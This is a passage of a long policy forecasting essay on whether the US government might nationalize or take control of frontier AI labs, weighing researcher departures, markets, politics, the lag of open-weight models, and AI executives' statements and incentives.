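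Investors are already becoming more cautious. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion in September and has since cut its target to $20 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, described a first instalment in early November, but the round was still open on 1 December. If private money ran short, a lab might ask Washington for help and officials could ask for control in return, so the high cost of AI could make a takeover more likely.

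### Whether the researchers would stay

An AI lab might decay if a government seized it, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years working on the technical side of a frontier lab. A government that seizes a steel mill, by contrast, can expect it to go on making steel. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February 2026 prompted the essay.

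The argument starts from how little of a lab's knowledge is written down. There is no fixed recipe for a frontier model, and training runs sometimes succeed or fail for reasons nobody understands. A small number of researchers have good judgement about what to try next, and they can easily leave. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, and many of them are already rich enough to turn down a large salary. They are also hard to replace, even with a lot of money. Meta recruited top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, in jhallard's judgement, still hadn't caught up with the leading labs by early 2026.

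jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it stops refusing military tasks. People stop working late, and the job takes twice as long as it normally would. Three or four important researchers resign within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models behave as intended. Investors notice the conflict and the departures, so the company's valuation falls and it struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees its debts in exchange for board seats and more classified work, which divides the staff into people with security clearances and people without. Customers then move to faster rivals, taking with them the usage data that helps to improve the models. By the end, the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

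Events since then have tested part of this story. Anthropic had a long public fight with the Pentagon and had to switch off two models for 18 days, yet its valuation rose from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion in November. Its revenue in the first half of the year grew by 1,300 percent, to $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". So political threats don't necessarily deter investors. But the government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, which is why the researchers leave in the story, and a court had blocked the harshest measures.

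Google's experience with military work is a guide to how staff might react to nationalization. In 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Only about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. The protest worked because Google's managers were free to drop the contract. If the government had ordered them to continue, the employees who objected could only have complied or resigned.

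A threat to resign is also more convincing when employees have somewhere else to go. When about 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, Microsoft had offered to hire them. jhallard's scenario involves one lab with independent rivals, so its researchers have plenty of offers. If the government controlled every leading American lab, researchers who resigned would have to move abroad, work on weaker models or leave the field. Classifying the research would make leaving even harder, because they couldn't legally take what they knew to a new employer.

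Secrecy rules would force some staff out of the labs, because many of the labs' Chinese researchers would probably fail to get a security clearance. A government could lose these researchers immediately, before anyone resigned in protest.

Pay is a bigger problem if the government owns a lab than if it only controls one. A researcher whose lab became a federal agency might be paid a civil-service salary and would no longer own shares that could rise in value. A private contractor can keep paying market rates. Some researchers would accept less out of patriotism, especially in a war. The physicists at Los Alamos did, but many went back to universities soon after the Second World War ended.

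jhallard also admits that the whole argument may get weaker with time, because the labs are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce. If 15 executives oversee mostly automated research, the government can put pressure on the executives or replace them, as it might with a defence contractor. Perhaps the last 50 researchers will remain irreplaceable, but nobody knows. The government might get more by waiting than by acting now. This is awkward for anyone who uses the talent objection against Aschenbrenner, because he expects the takeover to come when AI is close to automating AI research. The staff would then have the least leverage just as officials had the most reason to act.

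The objection also assumes that officials would foresee the damage. jhallard thinks this would be hard for them, because a government can easily check benchmark scores and compliance reports but not how fast a research team is working. A slowdown that officials don't expect won't deter them. The talent argument may therefore be a better guide to how a takeover would turn out than to whether it would happen.

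### Markets, pensions and foreign customers

The seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Together they design or make many of AI's chips and run many of its data centres, and Google also owns a competing lab. Their plans depend on AI companies continuing to grow. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald. If a takeover reduced the demand for computing power, the cloud companies would be left with contracts they no longer needed, and their suppliers and lenders might lose money too.

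Many ordinary savers would also lose money. American pension funds and retirement accounts often hold broad stock-market funds, which are heavily weighted toward technology companies and can now buy Anthropic too. Investors were already nervous. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their AI spending, according to Finance.ua. An unexpected seizure could easily cause a bigger fall, and few presidents would want the blame for it.

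Foreign customers might leave even if the government took control of a lab without taking ownership. The Fable 5 suspension showed them that Washington could cut them off within hours. If officials had permanent control over who may use a model, a foreign bank or hospital would have good reason to look for another supplier. A lab that lost its foreign sales would have less to spend on research, so government control would weaken the industry.

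But being important to the economy doesn't always protect a company from the state. In September 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and agreed to take nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG, because it feared their collapse would harm the rest of the economy. jhallard calls the equivalent danger for AI the "bailout trap". A lab in financial trouble could threaten so many other companies that officials would feel they had to rescue it, and they would probably ask for shares or board seats in return.

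A rescue like this could lead to partial or even total nationalization for reasons that have little to do with military stakes. But it wouldn't necessarily give officials control over AGI development. A government that only wanted to calm the markets could leave the lab's research alone and sell its shares later. The Treasury, for example, sold its last AIG shares in 2012.

### Free-market doctrine, lobbying and voters

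The term soft nationalization comes from a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, which argued that total nationalization is unlikely. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, so they would expect a single state programme to weaken that lead by removing rivals, incentives and different technical approaches. They have also relied more on private companies in many industries since the 1980s, and taking over AI would sharply reverse that trend. Companies like Google have built their long-term plans around AI and would fight a takeover in the courts and in Congress. Officials could also satisfy most of their security concerns with lesser measures. Those measures could add up to operational control, however, so this last reason counts only against total nationalization.

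In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" and "soft" nationalization. He uses "soft" to mean government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals, which differs from the term's original meaning. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting companies try different ones and compete. If the government owned part of the companies, officials would instead decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also worries about free speech. He thinks broad taxes or generally applicable regulations could deal with the problems that lead people to propose state ownership.

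Thierer argues about what the government should do, which matters to the forecast only if officials agree with him. He wrote partly because he feared they didn't. Senior Trump administration officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking a share of their ownership or profits, and he complained that some AI companies were promoting such ideas themselves.

*The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the administration had bought stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, starting with 9.9 percent of Intel. Republican officials were evidently less committed to free markets than the 2024 argument assumed. But the Intel deal was worth only $8.9 billion, and much of that came from grants the government had already promised. The same percentage of Anthropic would cost about $139 billion. The administration's willingness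 to buy cheap minority stakes is weak evidence that it would buy a frontier lab.

The industry also spends money on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, so the industry is funding opposing sides. The companies would presumably be more united against a government takeover. Direct access to the president may matter more than campaign money, as it did when phone calls from three businessmen weakened the June order on AI testing.

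Voters are less sympathetic to the companies. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Data centres became an important issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic định giá 1.500 tỷ USD trong đợt chào bán cổ phiếu* (2026), Democrats won control of Congress, and the newly elected Democratic governors of Texas and Georgia promised to stop the building of more data centres. WGCU reports that technology shares fell after the vote because investors expected the new Congress to be tougher on the industry.

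This hostility does not imply support for nationalization, because people who don't want a data centre near their homes have no obvious reason to want the government to own one. A Democratic Congress might be eager to regulate the labs, but it would probably hesitate to hand them to Trump, and he could veto a bill that nationalized them but kept them out of his control. A purchase on this scale would need money from Congress, so the election makes government ownership before 2029 less likely, though it does less to stop the president from using powers he already has.

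### Which objections apply to control as well

The purchase price and the doctrine of private ownership are objections only to government ownership. The departure of researchers, the loss of foreign customers and the industry's influence over the president are objections to both ownership and operational control. The cost of replacing private investment is also an objection to both if investors leave when officials take charge.

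The earlier illustrative calculation used a 0.3 chance of government ownership, and a 0.8 chance of any form of control, once officials believed the military case and the firms had proved unable to cope. If these objections lower those chances to 0.15 and 0.7, the overall chance of ownership falls from about 6 to about 3 percent, but the overall chance of control falls only from about 17 to about 15 percent.

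## The objection that capability spreads too fast to capture

A government that takes over a lab for military reasons needs the lab to have something rivals will lack for long enough to matter. If anyone can soon download a comparable model, even a cheap and popular takeover of a few labs would secure only a short head start.

The United States already has whatever lead its labs have, and its agencies can buy access to their models. A takeover is worthwhile only if it lengthens that lead or helps the government use it better.

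### How far behind the open models are

Capability spreads fastest through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These used to lag far behind closed models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on unusual machine-learning tasks, finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, although it didn't fully catch up.

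R1 shook the stock market because DeepSeek seemed to have made it so cheaply. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the o1 figure is largely a guess. Despite the excitement, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. They think two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

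There are now several estimates of the lag.

| Who measured it | Models or period | Abilities | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

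Epoch AI calculated the four-month lag by taking the best open model on each day and finding the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. This method is generous to open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in only 5 percent of simulated comparisons. The lag is six months if the open model must have the higher score.

The true gap may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although the companies that host open models for testers may also make them perform worse. Closed labs also don't always release their best models, and a government that took over a lab would get the unreleased ones too.

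In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own cyber tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also warns that the results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the big jump in cyber ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

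Later evidence suggests that this jump is hard to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of turning software flaws into working attacks. Z.ai reported more favorable results for its own model, GLM-5.3. It said the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

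Many developers don't need the best model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says Chinese labs are now the global default for open-weight AI, largely because of price. In AISI's network test, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. This is poor evidence of their share of all AI use, though, because, as Epoch AI cautions, most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter.

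### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every four months. A lab with a four-month lead over the best open model is then one doubling ahead. If the lab's model can do tasks that take a person 40 hours, the open model can do tasks that take 20.

Suppose the government takes over the lab and the disruption sets it back some months, while developers of open models carry on as before. The table shows the longest tasks that the lab's models and the open models could each complete a year later.

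| Delay caused by the takeover | The lab's model | Open model that started 4 months behind | Open model that started 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 hours | 160 hours | 95 hours |
| 3 months | 190 hours | 160 hours | 95 hours |
| 6 months | 113 hours | 160 hours | 95 hours |

If the government's lab is four months ahead of models anyone can download, a three-month delay uses up most of that lead and a six-month delay puts the lab behind. With a seven-month lead, the lab stays ahead in both cases, but by only one month after the longer delay. Delays this long are plausible if researchers resign, wait for security clearances or move to a secure site. The government could make up some of the time by giving the lab more chips.

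The result depends on how fast AI is improving. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a lab four months ahead of a rival has AI that can complete tasks only 1.4 times as long. At any rate of improvement, a six-month delay would put that lab two months behind.

The example is biased against a takeover because it assumes that the followers would progress just as fast without the leader's work to copy. If they progressed at half speed during a six-month stoppage because they had nothing new to copy, they would gain only three months on the lab, which would keep a one-month lead. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) questions whether Chinese labs depend this much on American models. It argues that distillation helps them but is not the main source of their progress.

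A lead of a few months can still help defenders. AISI calls it preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. Defenders may need all of that time. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. But officials can give defenders a head start just by delaying a model's release or limiting who can use it.

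### Whether adoption matters more than the lead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to doubt the value of a short lead. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to cover even technologies as important as electricity. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work and dangerous uses need careful testing. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to change their layouts and reorganize work.

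If they are right, a country that gets a better model four months early will hardly have begun to use it before its rivals have one. They also think governments would struggle to keep AI in a few hands, and that trying would concentrate power dangerously. They would rather strengthen society's defences, such as cybersecurity, so that it can cope with AI in many hands.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries pulled ahead in past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, even when others led in inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the most advanced science, especially chemistry, but the United States was better at spreading machine-based manufacturing, which Ding attributes to a broad supply of ordinary engineers. On this view, a government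 takeover that limited access to the best models could weaken the United States by slowing the adoption of AI. The US government presumably agrees at least in part, since it promotes exports of American AI.

This history is a good guide to economic growth over decades, but a weaker one to the military danger that Aschenbrenner describes. An intelligence agency can use a model to break into a network without waiting for thousands of firms to reorganize. Both arguments would also be much weaker if AI systems could do the work of adoption themselves, by redesigning a factory or rewriting a company's software. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Aschenbrenner about how much a lead is worth because they expect human institutions to remain the bottleneck, while he expects automated researchers to get around it.

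### Why the frontier might stay out of reach

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that it would become much harder for open models to compete. He argued that newcomers could keep up as long as labs published their methods, but that the labs were starting to keep their most important ideas secret. Two years later, the prediction has not clearly come true. Epoch AI's general measure of open models' lag has grown by only a month, and AISI's measure of their lag in cyber capabilities has shrunk.

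The cost of computing power is a better reason to expect a lasting gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways in which a poorer lab might make up for this:

- It could invent better methods, but richer labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent.
- It could copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But a copier still has to work out the details and train its own model, by which time the leader has moved on.
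- It could distil a stronger model. Epoch AI thinks this may cut the computing power needed several times over, but probably not tenfold.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a very small model, the small model scored 84 percent on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97, but 34 percent on difficult science questions, against R1's 72. A lab that copies this way can therefore look closer to the frontier on a popular test than it is.

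But high costs mainly make it hard to lead, and the objection holds as long as followers catch up soon afterwards. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing power, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. However, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening, and Epoch AI thinks export controls on chips make it unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

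A short lead could also grow if AI starts to do much of the research. A lab with more chips could run more automated researchers, and it could keep its best ones to itself. If they doubled its pace while everyone else's stayed the same, a four-month lead would grow to ten months in half a year, measured at the followers' pace. Epoch AI thinks such gains are small so far but will probably become important within a few years. Aschenbrenner expects the takeover at about that stage, so the government may capture a larger lead than today's four months. But a pause would also lose more progress then, because the lab would forgo two months of progress at the followers' pace for each month it stopped.

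### Taking control in order to stop open releases

Governments might take control of labs specifically to stop them from releasing weights, whereas the objection assumes that governments have to accept the spread of AI. AISI points out that a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have copied it, and that those people can remove its safeguards. Officials who wanted to prevent this would have to act before the release, so they would need control over one of the forecast's three decisions.

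China has moved furthest in this direction. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some of its most capable models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft covers models with at least two trillion parameters, models that took 10^26 calculations to train and models in the world's top ten. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering certain technology transfers at once, while officials took comments on the rest for a month.

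The draft doesn't ban open models. It leaves out open-source technology already in the public domain and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. In July Xi Jinping had called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance the two. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing can stop open releases if it wants to.

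Chinese companies are already releasing models more cautiously. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by mid-November, Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had made their newest models less able to carry out cyberattacks. The government has influenced what these companies release without taking them over.

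Seizing American labs wouldn't give Washington control of the leading open models, because those are Chinese. A takeover could stop American open releases and make closed American models harder to copy, but Z.ai and DeepSeek could still publish their models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate. So far, American officials have paid less attention to open models than to closed ones. The White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

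If China did close its best models, its government would still have them but the public would not, so how far open models lag would be a poor measure of the American lead over China. The closure would make a takeover look more worthwhile as a way to keep AI from criminals and small states, since fewer downloadable models would undercut it, but not as a way to stay ahead of China.

### Which facts would decide the matter

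The best test so far is how long open models take to match Mythos on private cybersecurity evaluations. A match within about seven months of its April 2026 release would have suggested that even the biggest jumps spread quickly. If a match takes 18 months, a government that captured the next model like Mythos would have time to use it. Public benchmarks can't settle this, because developers can tune their models to score well on them.

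The strength of the objection also depends on how far the labs' unreleased models are ahead of the public ones, and whether that gap grows as AI does more of the research. A lead that grew from four months to a year would greatly weaken the objection. Officials may learn of such a change before anyone else, through early access to the models.

The other unknown is how long a takeover would delay a lab's work. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 provides little evidence, because Anthropic kept its managers and plans. If the government ever takes charge of one lab's training, comparing how long that lab and its rivals take to produce their next models would show whether a lead can survive a takeover.

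## What the heads of AI companies expect

A government takeover would disrupt a lab much less if the people running it cooperated. AI executives' statements about nationalization are therefore evidence both of whether it will happen and of whether they would help or resist.

Press reports tend to treat all these remarks as predictions. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* grouped Alex Karp and Sam Altman under that headline, although Altman had said a government project might be a good thing. The table sorts the main statements of 2026 by their apparent purpose. A statement counts as a threat only if the speaker could help carry it out.

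| Speaker | When | Gist | Best read as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | March | AGI might be better as a government project | Wish |
| Sam Altman | March | Such a project isn't very likely | Prediction |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | March | Taking people's jobs and refusing the military leads to nationalization | Conditional prediction, and pressure on Anthropic |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March | Karp has a point | Agreement, without a forecast of his own |
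| David Sacks, former White House adviser | June | The labs' warnings have made state ownership popular | Criticism of the labs |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June | Officials should be able to block dangerous releases | Wish and bargaining position |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July | A US-led body should test models | Wish and bargaining position |
| Emil Michael, Pentagon | Autumn | Labs that don't cooperate may face export controls | Threat |
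| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | October | A joint standards body would protect the leading labs | Bargaining position |

### Predictions and warnings

Altman made both remarks in a question-and-answer session on X around 1 March. He said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that he didn't know what would happen, but "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. He was mildly sceptical of the forecast, though the first remark quoted alone makes him sound like a believer in it.

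Altman was renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon at the time, which gave him a reason to sound deferential. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he was "terrified of a world" in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government. But he also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". The journalist Casey Newton took this to mean that Altman didn't want nationalization, at least not yet. Newton thought a deal that other labs could sign might reduce the pressure on the industry.

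Karp was much blunter that same week at a summit in Washington run by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said that if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar job and also refused to help the military, the result would be "nationalization of our technology", and he used a slur for anyone who doubted it. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company was about*, adds that Karp feared a "horseshoe effect", in which the left and the right agree on nothing except nationalizing the industry. Musk replied "Good point" on social media.

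Gizmodo read Karp's speech as an ultimatum to do what the Trump administration asks or be nationalized. Karp could not nationalize a company himself, but he had an interest in making Anthropic give in. Gioino points out that Palantir's military software relies on models from other companies, including Claude, so a ban on Anthropic would have forced Palantir to rebuild some of its products mid-contract.

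Sacks blamed the labs' own publicity. On 5 June he wrote that Altman and Amodei had begun to walk back their claims of massive job losses, but that the claims had already damaged public trust. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that Sacks could "almost support" Bernie Sanders's plan for half-public ownership "as a stupidity tax". He didn't support it, and warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government that was already under way. He was probably wrong that Amodei had begun to retreat. In an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang published on 17 June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei described his worry about job losses as "still the same order of concern".

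Karp and Sacks both describe a takeover driven by voters angry about jobs, while Aschenbrenner describes one driven by officials frightened about war. Dividends or a tax could satisfy angry voters without giving the government any say over what the labs train. The warnings from Karp and Sacks are therefore some evidence that public ownership is becoming popular, but hardly any evidence for The Project.

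### What the lab leaders say they want

Amodei already wanted outsiders to share in his decisions before the clash with the Pentagon. In November 2025, he said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg, 2025). After the clash, he told The Economist that a technology this powerful was bound to produce a "precipitating event" that made people notice it, and that its balance of power had become an urgent issue (*An interview with Dario Amodei*).

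Chang asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, why the US government wouldn't take over the company. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO through the company's*, he answered that AI is the first revolutionary technology to come mainly from private companies, and that he wouldn't have chosen this. But he opposed a complete takeover because he fears either companies or the government having the technology without checks. A week earlier, he had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments, and had told ABC News that this power should work "in a narrow way" (Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026)).

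Hassabis has talked for years about an "international CERN equivalent for AI". CERN is the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern together. In January 2026 he explained why nothing that ambitious was close. He said that even if the whole West agreed to a pause, "it's no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment" (New Savanna (2026)).

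By July Hassabis was proposing a body that Washington could set up by itself. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) says it would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. He modelled it on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The labs would fund the new body, and testing would be voluntary at first and compulsory later, according to The Decoder. The proposal would make the forecast partly true only if federal officials, rather than the industry's own body, had the final say over releases.

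At a staff meeting in mid-October, Altman described three possible endings to the AI race. The Information first reported his remarks in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*, citing unnamed people who knew what he had said.

- An international agency would inspect the most advanced AI systems, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Altman reportedly preferred this.
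- The main labs would merge or work under a single international consortium, which would supply models to the participating countries. He called this the "Demis plan".
- One company would build self-improving AI first and use its economic power to cut off its rivals' chips. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

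A takeover by the US government isn't on the list. The closest item is the Demis plan, which would bring the labs together but make them answer to many countries. Altman has long preferred inspectors. HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力* reports that in May 2023 he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay saying that the world might eventually need an agency like the IAEA to inspect and audit advanced AI projects. That makes Sutskever a supporter of international inspection, which is different from expecting a national takeover.

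OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a self-regulatory organization along the lines Hassabis proposed, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and plan to launch it by early 2027. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang object even to this, arguing that such rules would mainly protect the market leaders from competition, according to Inc. Russia. Zuckerberg's own AI chief, Alexandr Wang, seems more worried. In November Wang wrote that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path" (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*).

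### Why a takeover needs willing executives

Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, and existing law gives the president no clear way to force them to. Executives who agree can sign contracts giving officials the final say over training and releases, which would leave courts nothing to decide. They can also hand over unreleased models, explain undocumented methods, and ask their researchers to stay. If they refuse, they can sue and tell their staff why they oppose the merger.

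The head of a company can't always give this consent alone. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board and, through the board, remove Amodei. The company has also had public shareholders since November. Hassabis runs DeepMind, but Alphabet owns it and would have to agree to give it up.

Rivals would also have to agree to work together. Amodei told Chang that he left OpenAI because he couldn't trust its leadership, and that it's very hard to keep working with people whose values "are not what they say they are". He spoke warmly of Hassabis, whom he has known for 15 years and whose company sells computing power to Anthropic. On this evidence, Amodei might conceivably accept a merger of Anthropic and DeepMind, but he would probably have to be forced into one with OpenAI.

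Even if all the executives wanted a joint project, they might never start one, because each lab could wait for the others to move first. Altman told his staff in October that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. A government order that bound all the labs at once would remove this problem, and some people at the labs have more or less asked for one. In July more than 1,200 lab employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking Washington to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September executives increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own.

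So an executive might welcome being compelled by the government, as long as the rule applied to everyone. But these people were asking for a limit on how fast AI is developed, and someone can want the government to enforce that limit without wanting it to take over development.

Executives may also consent because refusing looks worse. Trump praised Amodei for his reaction to the export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5: "He responded to us very quickly, because you know it's tremendous liability" (Bloomberg, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026). Amodei complied while publicly disputing the reasons for the order. Executives could agree to a merger under similar pressure.

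### What they would gain and lose

The most obvious gain for the companies is protection from competition. If the state ran one frontier programme and rationed the chips, the companies inside it would have no new rivals at home. Critics already suspect this motive behind much weaker proposals. When Amodei called for powers to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's lead.

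Public money would attract some labs more than others. OpenAI has large losses and is still trying to complete a funding round, while Anthropic has just raised more than $100 billion. Altman therefore has more reason than Amodei to be interested in a federal partner, and his interest could grow quickly if investors lost confidence.

The third benefit is legal protection. Labs whose agents break into other companies' systems have to worry about lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors that build military equipment to the government's precise specifications from some claims over design defects. It isn't clear how far this protection would extend to AI, and it wouldn't cover a model that a lab designed for itself. But a government that directed the work would at least share the blame. A government order to slow down together would also protect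 the labs from the antitrust suits that a private agreement might bring.

But the executives have a great deal of money at stake. According to a Fortune headline in October, Anthropic's seven cofounders together held about $200 billion in the company, divided almost evenly. That is nearly $29 billion each. They would be paid if the government bought the company at a fair price. But if it took control and left them their shares, they might get nothing for the customers and products the company had to give up, because the state usually doesn't compensate owners for regulation. Founders who cared only about money might therefore prefer total nationalization, which most forecasters consider unlikely, to operational control, which they consider more plausible.

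According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. It can't cancel about 80 percent of that, or roughly $414 billion. A lab with such bills can't easily accept limits on its sales unless the government takes over some of the payments. The stock-market listing probably made Anthropic harder to take over by agreement.

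Under nationalization, the executives would also lose the power to decide how their models are used. Amodei risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude, so he seems unlikely to volunteer for an arrangement in which he couldn't set any.

### How much their statements count as evidence

Unlike outsiders, the executives have seen their unreleased models, talk to senior officials, and know what terms they would accept. But they have no special knowledge of what a president would do in an emergency, and events in 2026 suggest that they can be as surprised as anyone. The Fable 5 order, for example, gave Anthropic hardly any time to react.

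Heads of AI companies also speak to several audiences at once, so one who privately expected a government takeover might still call it unlikely, for example to keep investors and staff calm. Suppose an executive would say "unlikely" 90 percent of the time if no takeover was coming, and 80 percent of the time if one was. Someone who had put the chance of a takeover at 20 percent should then lower it only to about 18 percent after hearing the executive say "unlikely."

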